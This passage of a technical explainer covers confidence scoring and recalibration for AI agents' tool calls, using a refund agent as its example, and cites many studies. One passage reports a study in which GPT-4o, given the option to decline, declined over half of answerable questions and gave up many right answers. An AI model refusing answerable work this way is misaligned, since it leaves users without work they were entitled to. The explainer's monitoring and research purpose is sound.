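**Request-PMI** (pointwise mutual information) corrects for values that are likely whatever the customer asked. The software runs the scorer twice, once with the full context and once with the request removed, and subtracts:

PMI(o) = log P(o | full context) − log P(o | context without the request)

Here o is the proposed call, and the calculation again covers only the argument values. Suppose the scorer, like the agent, leans towards refunding whole orders:

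| Amount | Probability with the request | Probability without it | Teacher forcing (log-probability) | Request-PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (whole order) | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.69 | −0.34 |
| 48 (broken item) | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.92 | 2.08 |

Teacher forcing ranks the wrong amount first, but request-PMI correctly ranks 48 first because the customer's message multiplies its probability by eight and lowers the probability of 84.

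**Tool-choice competition** checks only the function, not its arguments. The software compares the scorer's probability for the agent's function with its probabilities for similar functions (four in the tests). For the refund agent, the similar functions might send a replacement or issue store credit. This check would catch a refund to a customer who had asked for a replacement, but not a refund of the wrong amount.

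### Which errors each method catches

The table gives AUROC for one of the closed models, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as scorer. BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. AppWorld has agents write code to operate simulated apps, NESTFUL requires calls that use the results of other calls, and xLAM is a set of mostly simple calls.

| Test set | Where the errors lie | Verdict | Teacher forcing | Request-PMI | Agent's stated confidence |
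|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | The action as a whole | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| BFCL, basic | The action as a whole | 0.733 | 0.633 | – | 0.703 |
| BFCL v3, short calls | Argument values | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| NESTFUL | Argument values | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| BFCL, required argument withheld | Argument values | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | 0.528 |
| xLAM | Argument values, in easy calls | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
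| BFCL, risk of a wrong function | The function | 0.592 | – | – | 0.624 |

On the last set, tool-choice competition scored 0.681, better than either the verdict or the agent's stated confidence.

The pattern broadly fits what the methods measure, and a further test on NESTFUL supports this difference between the methods. Zhao and colleagues computed the share of literal argument values that were correct in each call. Teacher forcing had a rank correlation of 0.41 with that share, and the verdict had 0.02. A wrong refund amount is this kind of error, so the verdict alone would be a poor choice for the refund agent.

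Several of the gaps in the table are small, though. On NESTFUL, teacher forcing leads stated confidence by only 0.023. The verdict's 0.720 on xLAM also depends on letting the scorer answer freely. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of a forced "YES" and a forced "NO", the verdict was close to chance.

A score based on whether the call satisfied the tool's schema had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51, because nearly all the calls from the closed models were valid.

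### Compared with asking or resampling the agent

The verdict's largest gain over stated confidence came on hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Across 139 solutions by one of the closed models, the verdict had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. This shows that another model can spot errors in code that the agent reports with confidence. But the scorer was a large open-weight model, not one of the small ones that make the method cheap to run, so the result may not hold for a 14-billion-parameter model.

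With the smaller scorer, the verdict beat the closed model's stated confidence by an average of only 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.043) across five datasets and 2,439 decisions. This average excludes the dataset with withheld arguments, where the verdict performed at chance. For the three open-weight agents, the verdict only tied with stated confidence on BFCL. Request-PMI did better on the same agents' xLAM calls, where it reached 0.72 to 0.79 and beat stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28, with the largest gains where the agent's own estimate was barely better than guessing.

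Resampling worked less well on agents that rarely vary. The researchers drew five samples per request at a temperature of 0.8 and used agreement among them as the score. For the two closed models, 94% to 96% of resampled calls were identical, and agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for teacher forcing and request-PMI. Request-PMI beat agreement by 0.19 for one model and 0.14 for the other. On requests where all five samples matched, agreement can't separate right calls from wrong ones, but teacher forcing still had an AUROC of 0.72.

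Raising the temperature might produce more variety, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so its operators can't try this.

Agreement between samples predicted correctness better for agents whose answers varied more. For one such family of open-weight models, agreement scored 0.76 to 0.81, and neither the best single alternative nor a combination of methods clearly beat it. Across all five agents, the correlation between how often samples were unanimous and how well agreement predicted correctness was −0.96. Five agents is a small sample, but the direction of the correlation makes sense. An operator with a variable agent may do just as well by resampling, though this requires several extra generations per decision.

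For code, an operator who has tests should run them. Grouping samples by their results on public tests gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, compared with 0.52 to 0.64 for agreement between the texts alone on the same data.

### When a higher score means a worse call

On some kinds of task, the calls that teacher forcing scores as more probable are wrong more often. If partial refunds are such a task, a gate that executes high-scoring calls will tend to pay out incorrect refunds and hold up correct ones.

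Reversing the score fixes this, but an operator can only know to do so from past calls that someone has marked right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues fitted the direction of each score on held-out calls and warn against reusing a direction fitted on one kind of task for another. A change in the refund policy or the mix of requests could require a new check.

Operators often don't know in advance whether errors will be in the arguments or in the whole action. In that case, the researchers recommend ranking the calls by the verdict and by teacher forcing, reversing either ranking if past data show it is backwards, and averaging the two. A trained combination of the scores did no better in their main comparison on BFCL. On NESTFUL, adding request-PMI to the average lowered its AUROC from 0.655 to 0.625.

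The average mainly protects against choosing the wrong method. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each fixed choice fell short of the best available score on six types of task. The worst shortfall was 0.180 for the verdict, 0.165 for teacher forcing and 0.019 for the average. The last figure understates the simple average's shortfall, because it counts the 0.697 that a trained combination achieved on the set with withheld arguments. The simple average reached about 0.62 there, so its worst shortfall is closer to 0.08, which is still well below that of either method alone.

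An operator who hosts two scorers can also use disagreement between their verdicts to predict errors. With Qwen and Gemma as the scorers, this gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80.

### Cost and delay

Scoring takes little compute because the second model generates at most one token. Teacher forcing needs one pass over existing text, request-PMI needs two, and the verdict needs one pass and one new token. On one L40S graphics card, with a 14-billion-parameter scorer and about 1,500 tokens of context, the median time was 123 milliseconds for the verdict and 159 for teacher forcing. The researchers timed 40 calls, one after another. A busy service, or an agent with a context of many thousands of tokens, would need separate measurements.

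The smaller scorer is enough for teacher forcing, where its AUROC stayed within 0.015 of the larger model's in all six comparisons. Request-PMI scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower with the smaller model. The verdict did better with the larger model in six of nine comparisons, so an operator who wants to use it should plan to run the larger one.

Zhao and colleagues propose running the scorer while the tool runs, which hides the delay. They also let the tool call go ahead if the scorer takes too long, so that a fault in the check never stalls the agent. Neither choice suits refunds, because the score would arrive after the money had been sent, and every refund would go through if the scorer crashed. It would be safer to wait a sixth of a second for the score and have a person review any refund that has no score.

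### A gate for people, or feedback for the agent

The simplest use of the score is to accept the more trusted half of the decisions and send the rest for review. The gains mentioned earlier look different when compared with each test's starting accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy of all decisions | Accuracy of the accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| xLAM | 36.7% | 52.4% |
| tau2-bench, whole runs | 77.2% | 86.7% |
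| xLAM, one planted error per run | 54.2% | 84.3% |
| NESTFUL, one planted error per run | 61.3% | 83.2% |

On ordinary xLAM errors, almost half of the accepted calls were still wrong, which is too many to let them through unattended. Results were much better on the planted errors, but a deliberately corrupted call is probably easier to notice than an agent's own plausible mistake.

The score was more useful for deciding which call to check. With one check allowed per run, choosing the call by its score repaired the planted error in 92% of xLAM runs and 65% of NESTFUL runs, compared with 42% and 40% when choosing at random.

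They also tried showing the agent the confidence score alongside the tool's result after each step, before it chose what to do next. On NL2BASH, where agents write shell commands, the share of 193 tasks completed rose from 39.9% to 51.8%. On a difficult set of 417 AppWorld tasks, it rose from 59.5% to 73.1%.

Those gains could have come just from reminding the agent to be careful, so the researchers repeated the runs with random numbers in place of the scores. On AppWorld, random numbers raised success to 72.7%, almost exactly as much as the real scores did. On NL2BASH, they raised it to 44.0%, which was not significantly different from showing no number and was 7.8 percentage points lower than with the real scores. Telling the NL2BASH agent about an audit without showing it a number had no benefit.

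Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that AppWorld's errors are usually easy to notice, because failing code raises an error message that the agent can respond to without a score. In a sample of runs on NL2BASH, by contrast, half of the wrong steps produced clean, plausible output. The displayed scores also predicted success on NL2BASH, with an AUROC of 0.64, but were no better than chance on the AppWorld set. The random control isn't perfect, since the random numbers varied about twice as much as the real scores and fell to very low values more often. But without it, the AppWorld result would have looked like good evidence for the method.

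A wrong refund resembles the NL2BASH errors, because the payment system reports success whatever the amount. But the agent receives the feedback only after the tool has run. The feedback is therefore useful for actions the agent can redo, such as a search or a draft, while a payment needs the gate.

### Errors outside the proposed call

A scorer can only evaluate the information it is given. If the order record gives the wrong price for the broken item, the call may match the request and still refund the wrong amount. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions that a reader could judge from the context, the schema and the call.

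Steps that the agent leaves out are harder still to catch, because a missing call has no tokens to score. The researchers name tau2-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark, as the one setting where the method fails, since most errors there are omissions. Scores for whole runs helped rank them, as the table above shows, but the benchmark has no labels for whether each call was correct. The refund agent does the same kind of work, and if it never checks whether an order is eligible, each call it does make can still score well. The operator can guard against that particular omission with ordinary code that refuses any refund without a prior eligibility check.

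## Why the scores misstate the chance of being right

A refund decision that scores 0.9 often has a much lower than 90% chance of being right. The main reason is that the training methods that make models more useful also tend to push their probabilities towards 1. How the agent writes its answer and how the operator asks about it also distort the score, but the operator can reduce some of these distortions without retraining the model.

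### What each stage of training rewards

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a token comes next a fraction p of the time in similar texts, and the model gives it probability q. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the average penalty is:

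−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q equals p. If 60% of the refunds in some kind of conversation cover the whole order, the model minimizes its average penalty by giving the full amount a probability of 0.60. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. Training on such a penalty explains why models tend to be fairly well calibrated right after pretraining.

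Two later training stages turn the model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards replies that people prefer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the second stage encourages a model to put its probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer occurs.

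Early studies disagreed about which training stage worsens calibration. Tian and colleagues found that human-feedback training generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. A 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues attributed the problem mainly to instruction tuning and to training text written by other models. The effects of the two stages are hard to separate because Llama-2's chat version went through instruction tuning before human-feedback training.

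*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures the combined effect of these later stages on six open models, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average ECE rose from 0.06 before to 0.19 after. It reached 0.22 when the researchers also used the chat format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points over the same two steps. The increase in ECE varied a lot between models. Before the chat format was added, the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 0.057 to 0.080, while that of Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.062 to 0.384.

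### Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward

Developers of reasoning models add another stage, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward favors certainty even where the model has no grounds for it. Suppose the full refund is right for 60% of a certain kind of message, the partial refund is right for the other 40%, and nothing in the message shows which case applies. A model that proposes the full refund with probability q earns, on average:

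0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The average reward is 0.52 when q is 0.6, which matches the full refund's chance of being right, and rises to 0.60 when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of the full refund towards 1, although that refund is still wrong 40% of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this in Qwen3-8B in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained the model with GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. During training, the model's average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

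Across five math benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The ECE of the token-based score fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because more of the confident answers were right, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.796 to 0.749. Ma and colleagues report that a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That measure should be part of the ECE, yet it is larger than the ECE in several of their results, so it deserves less weight than the other figures.

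The effect is easier to see where training doesn't change accuracy much. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and then tested it on six other datasets. Accuracy on those datasets barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but the ECE of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen3-8B on math and tested it on other kinds of questions. Accuracy fell from 51.4% to 47.2%, while the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.34 to 0.48. Token probabilities were no better on those questions, with an ECE of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.50. An agent trained mostly on math and code could have the same problem with refunds.

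Ma and colleagues also offer a theory. They first argue that the best solution under a right-or-wrong reward puts all the probability on a single text. This claim is too strong, because when several texts are right, any split of probability among them earns the same reward. Training on this reward can therefore leave the probability spread across them, though nothing in the reward favors that.

Their second argument is that improving accuracy and improving calibration pull the model in opposite directions. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves some goal fastest. For the gradients of accuracy and calibration, they derive a product whose sign shows whether the two agree:

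⟨∇J_acc, ∇J_cal⟩ = −(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

Here R is 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, φ is the confidence attached to that answer, c is the average confidence, and ℓ is the penalty for poor calibration. If the model is overconfident, more confidence means a larger penalty, so ∂ℓ/∂c is positive. If right answers also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive. The product is then negative, so a step towards higher accuracy makes calibration worse.

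However, the derivation treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target. A step that makes more answers right also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. With a squared penalty, this effect is always at least as large as the one in the formula, so the conflict disappears when both are counted. This is consistent with the fall in ECE during the researchers' own training run. The conflict doesn't hold in general, though it may still arise in methods that adjust confidence towards a fixed label.

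### Training the confidence as well

Damani and colleagues' remedy, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. A model can't earn a good reward by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and giving it a confidence of 0. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the best confidence is q = p, which gives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0, while one with an even chance of being right earns 0.25 on average.

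A logarithmic penalty would not be safe in the same way, because an answer with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

On HotpotQA, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a right-or-wrong reward, at almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On the six other datasets, the ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Other researchers found larger drops in accuracy. In Lee and Lee's tests on math, RLCR lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 7 points for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. In Ma and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, although that competition has only 30 problems.

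Ma and colleagues designed DCPO to avoid this trade-off. It scores the answer and the stated confidence separately, and uses each score to train only the corresponding tokens. The target for the confidence combines whether this answer was right with how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right, which is a steadier signal. Across the five math benchmarks, DCPO matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and the ECE doubled.

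*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that models tend to use only a few values when they write their confidence as a number, so right and wrong answers often get the same one. Its method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes the score from their probabilities in the same way as P(True). But CREDO trains the two probabilities directly to match the outcomes, which is impossible with a number that the model has to sample as text. The table shows the results of one training run of each method on Qwen3-8B, tested on math.

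| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward only | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

DCPO's calibration was worse than plain GRPO's in this comparison, contrary to what its inventors found, possibly because Fan and colleagues asked every model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which may have helped the GRPO model. CREDO also offered many more possible thresholds, since its scores on programming problems took 932 distinct values, while those of the other trained models took between 10 and 17. Half of DCPO's answers shared its highest score.

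One of their methods needs no training. If a model states its confidence as a decimal such as 0.8, the software can average all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For the GRPO model, this raised the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.886, though the ECE hardly changed. An operator whose provider returns log-probabilities could try it with a few lines of code.

The other remedies require access to the model's parameters and many questions with known answers. All the tests used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none involved tool calls. An operator who rents a commercial agent could instead train a separate model to judge its decisions. Damani and colleagues tried this with a second 7-billion-parameter model, which had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA but a worse 0.24 on the other datasets. The judge would therefore need training examples from the operator's own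 refunds.

### Several wordings for one answer

When the same answer can be written in several ways, such as 48 and 48.00, its score is usually too low. The score includes only the probability of the version the agent wrote and leaves out the probability of the others.

The size of the error depends on the format. A multiple-choice letter has almost no competing wordings, a tool call has a few, and a free-text explanation has a huge number. The error can also change after training. Suppose the right amount in a tool call is 48, and a model gives "48" a probability of 0.5, "48.00" a probability of 0.3 and "84" a probability of 0.2. After further training, the model stops writing "48.00" and gives "48" a probability of 0.8. The score of the right call has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, although the model is no surer about the amount. This may explain some of the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues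 measured, since a right-or-wrong reward can make a model settle on one wording as well as on one answer. Operators should therefore not reuse an old threshold with a new version of a model.

### An answer that follows its own reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. If the reasoning ends with "so the customer should get $84 back", the model will almost certainly write 84 in the call. The score then mostly measures whether the call agrees with the reasoning, which may be wrong.

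The probability that the agent will propose 84 is a sum over all the chains of reasoning r that it could write:

P(84 | request) = Σ_r P(r | request) × P(84 | r, request)

The software uses only the last factor, which is the probability of the answer given the one chain that the agent wrote. Suppose 55% of the possible chains conclude that the whole order qualifies for a refund, and 45% conclude that only the broken item does. After either conclusion, the model writes the matching amount with a probability of 0.99. Every call then scores 0.99, even though the agent is split almost evenly between the two amounts.

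Damani and colleagues observed such saturation on HotpotQA. They averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens after the model had finished reasoning, and these averages had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. Since 63% of the answers were right, the average score must have been about 0.99 if the model was overconfident throughout. They attribute the saturation to the model committing to an answer while it reasons.

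Yet the same score had the best AUROC of any method tested on HotpotQA, at 0.72, slightly ahead of RLCR's 0.69. Differences between scores such as 0.98 and 0.9999 still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Rounding the scores to two decimal places could lose much of this information, so an operator should store the full log-probabilities.

To estimate how often the agent would reach each conclusion, the software has to resample the reasoning as well as the call. This takes more compute and helps only if the agent's reasoning varies between samples. A second model that scores the call can avoid the problem if the operator leaves the agent's reasoning out of its input, but it then has to work out the right amount without that reasoning.

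### Answers the model takes to be its own

Asking a model to judge an answer introduces another error when the model treats the answer as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model the same question and answer in two ways, placing the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right.

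| How the researchers measured confidence | Average rise when the answer appeared as the model's own | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| A stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 |

These are averages over the six open models on MMLU. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with rises in confidence of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would instead have made the user's answers look better.

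The researchers made each model judge all four options for every question, so most of the answers in the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have chosen. The bias therefore comes from where the answer appears, whether or not the model wrote it. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. Instead, the totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

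This design exaggerates the benefit of moving the answer to the user's turn. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all the answers would have improved the ECE. But the ECE of P(True) also improved on tasks without listed options, by 0.142 on school math problems and by 0.063 on an open-ended version of MMLU. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the change helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

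The refund agent's operator can fix this at no extra cost by having the checking prompt present the proposed call in the user's message, as a colleague's suggestion, instead of asking the agent whether it is sure about what it just did. The operator would then need to set the threshold again, since the scores will be lower.

### Whether to go ahead at all

An agent also has to decide whether to act, look something up or ask for help. It can be too reluctant to act even when it is overconfident in its answer.

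In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 four-option factual questions. Its raw probabilities were far too high. The researchers had to divide its logits by 4.1 to make the probabilities match its accuracy, which would turn a probability of 0.99 between two options into about 0.75. But when they added an option to decline, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 63.7% to 30.0%. Per hundred questions, it gave about 23 fewer wrong answers and about 34 fewer right ones.

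The prompt encouraged this caution with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and a reminder that it was better to be safe than sorry. An agent with similar instructions could search for facts it already knows and still be too sure of its final answer. An operator who logs both kinds of decision should measure them separately, because one correction is unlikely to suit both.

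GPT-4o's confidence did predict when it would decline to answer. The researchers used the corrected log-probabilities from the first round, when the model could not decline, to predict its behavior in the second. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 0.77. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty or topic. The other three models the study analyzed behaved similarly.

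An experiment on Gemma 3 27B showed that changing the model's confidence changes how often it declines to answer. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished high-confidence questions from low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted it while the model answered new questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift in the probabilities of the options, and most of the rest came from a change in how the model acted on those probabilities.

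Operators would still do better with a simple gate outside the model than by letting the model decide when to answer. When GPT-4o could decline, its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its log-probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve, a threshold could have accepted the same share of questions, 43%, and about nine in ten of the accepted answers would have been right.

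The wording of the instructions matters too. The researchers told Gemma to seek advice whenever its confidence fell below a given threshold. With the prompt they had used for the other models, Gemma sought advice on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases of that prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma sought advice on more than 80% of questions at the highest threshold.

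### Log-probabilities or stated confidence

Each of these causes affects log-probabilities and stated confidence to different degrees, which helps explain why studies disagree about which is better. The comparison by Tian and colleagues made stated confidence popular. For GPT-3.5 on a set of trivia questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, and asking for two guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.050. The model's probabilities had an ECE of 0.140, but the researchers estimated these from how often ten sampled answers agreed, because many providers hid their models' token probabilities. Their results for commercial models therefore compare stated confidence with resampling and provide little evidence about log-probabilities.

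Later studies of models trained with a right-or-wrong reward did examine the token probabilities. The table compares AUROC figures from Ma and colleagues (five math benchmarks), Damani and colleagues (HotpotQA and six other datasets) and Lee and Lee (six math benchmarks and other questions).

| Model and test | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, five math benchmarks, before training | 0.796 | 0.609 |
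| Qwen3-8B, five math benchmarks, after training | 0.749 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA, after training | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other datasets, after training | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, six math benchmarks, after training | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, other questions, after training | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Token probabilities ranked the answers better in every case except the last, where neither score was much use. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found in their work on tool calls that reading a judge's verdict from its token probability usually worked better than asking the same judge for a number.

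Hsiao found the reverse for recent GPT models that judge the quality of text. The study compared two methods. G-Eval, the token-based method, asks for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The other method asks for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. In the versions that Hsiao recommends, the prompt also warns the model that it has been overconfident in the past and asks it to argue both sides before deciding. On summaries that experts had rated, stated confidence matched the experts' ratings steadily better from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while G-Eval's agreement with them went up and down. From GPT-5.2 onwards, stated confidence also held up better on qualities that the experts disagreed about, such as relevance.

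Most of the improvement in calibration came from the warning. On a separate test of whether texts were faithful to their sources, the warning lowered the calibration error of newer models by 3.6 percentage points without reducing their accuracy. The complete prompt raised accuracy by 0.7 points in newer models but lowered it by 1.8 points in older ones, which may be why earlier studies had less success with stated confidence.

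Several differences between the tasks could explain the disagreement. A refund amount is right or wrong, and the doubt about it is concentrated in a few tokens, whereas the relevance of a summary is a matter of degree, and a single rating token has to combine many considerations. Arguing both sides lets the model weigh them before it writes a number. G-Eval also used a different prompt without the debate, so the comparison wasn't between two ways of reading the same output. Hsiao measured agreement with human ratings on these summaries, while the studies in the table measured how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Hsiao explicitly leaves out tasks with checkable answers, including many agent tasks.

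Stated confidence also differs from the token probabilities in more than precision. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual questions. The correlation was low partly because both scores often bunch near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. Stated confidence was also less well calibrated in instruction-tuned models than in base models, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191.

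Prompting did little to align the models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. Praise, criticism and even irrelevant remarks raised stated confidence and weakened its link to those probabilities. Asking the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference. A customer's angry message could therefore change the confidence an agent states without changing the chance that its refund decision is correct.

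For the refund amount, it is better to start with the token probabilities of the argument, preferably from a model that hasn't read the agent's reasoning. For questions such as whether the reply to the customer is clear and polite, it may work better to ask a recent model how confident it is, using a prompt that warns it about overconfidence and asks it to argue both sides.

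## Recalibrating the score and setting the threshold for action

An operator can correct a miscalibrated score by comparing it with the outcomes of past decisions. The operator labels decisions from the real task, fits a correction on some of them, checks it on the rest, sets a threshold for action based on the consequences of errors, and keeps checking once the agent is running.

### Collecting and splitting the decisions

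Most of the work is labelling. For the refund agent, someone has to compare a few hundred proposed refunds with the customers' messages and orders, and mark each one right or wrong. The sample should cover the whole range of scores, because if people label only the calls that the gate stops, the operator never learns how many of the accepted calls are wrong.

The decisions used to fit a correction must come from the same agent it will be applied to, doing the same kind of work. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections fitted on one model or set of math problems by applying them unchanged to another. One flexible correction, fitted on Qwen3-4B, raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the same problems by 0.46. Corrections fitted to Llama on hard problems raised its ECE on easier ones by about 0.2,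 although corrections fitted on the easier problems helped on the hard ones.

The operator also needs separate decisions for checking the correction, because a flexible correction can memorise the examples used to fit it. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested several corrections on Laya, a small model that chooses among listed options, such as topics for a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. Their 1,065 test items were synthetic and labelled by a language model. Isotonic regression, described below, brought the average ECE across groups of questions to zero on the items used for fitting, but only to 0.108 on other items, compared with 0.143 for the raw scores.

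If labels are scarce, the operator can divide them into five parts, fit the correction on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. All decisions about one customer should go into the same part, because near-copies in the fitting and test data make a correction look better than it is. Khan and Misri's best-known method lowered the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073 with random parts, but only to 0.099 when they held out a whole test set at a time.

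### Three ways to correct a score

Temperature scaling uses the temperature setting from the first section, with a value T fitted to the labelled decisions:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software chooses the temperature T that minimizes the average of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct option. A T above 1 lowers overconfident scores. For example, a score of 0.98 on a yes-or-no verdict means odds of 49 to 1. A T of 2 takes the square root of those odds, giving 7 to 1, or a score of 0.875.

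Many token scores, such as the lowest probability among a call's arguments, are single numbers with no list of options. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, can correct these:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b)))

Here s is the raw score, and logistic regression on the right-or-wrong labels fits a and b. When b is zero, this is temperature scaling of a yes-or-no score, with T = 1/a. The shift b matters because temperature alone always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, even if refunds with that score are right 70% of the time. A negative a means that decisions with higher scores were wrong more often, the reversal described earlier.

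Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing function f that minimizes:

Σ_i (y_i − f(s_i))²

Here y_i is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The software sorts the decisions by score and merges neighbouring bands wherever accuracy falls as the score rises. Suppose four bands of 20 refunds each have accuracies of 0.60, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.90, from the lowest scores to the highest. The software merges the middle two into one band with a corrected score of 0.725.

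| Correction | What the software fits | Labels needed per group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One number | About 10 | Cannot shift scores up or down |
| Logistic (Platt) | Two numbers | About 20 | Assumes a smooth curve of one shape |
| Isotonic | A series of steps | About 80 | Gives scores of exactly 0 or 1 in small groups |

Each label count is the point at which that method had removed at least 35% of the calibration error in Khan and Misri's tests. Logistic scaling overtook temperature scaling at about 40 labels per group. In a group of only 25 items, isotonic regression gave every item a score of exactly 0 or 1, and a refund with a score of 1 would pass any threshold.

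Ma, Schell and colleagues found that 50 labels were enough for a large improvement, and that harder problems needed fewer labels. A small sample of easy problems contains hardly any confident mistakes to learn from. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a hundred labels would include only about five errors, so its operator may need several hundred.

Studies disagree about temperature scaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective method. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found it generally ineffective and found that logistic and isotonic corrections performed about equally well. For a single token score and a few hundred labels, logistic scaling is a sensible first choice.

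### What a correction leaves unchanged

A correction that always increases with the raw score changes calibration but not ranking. A refund that scored above another still does, so AUROC and the accuracy of the top-scoring half stay the same. Better calibration therefore doesn't make a weak score useful. On hard math problems, Ma, Schell and colleagues used isotonic regression to lower the ECE of Llama's answer-token scores from 0.622 to 0.064. A constant score of 0.35, the model's accuracy, would also have had an ECE close to zero, like the constant in the first section.

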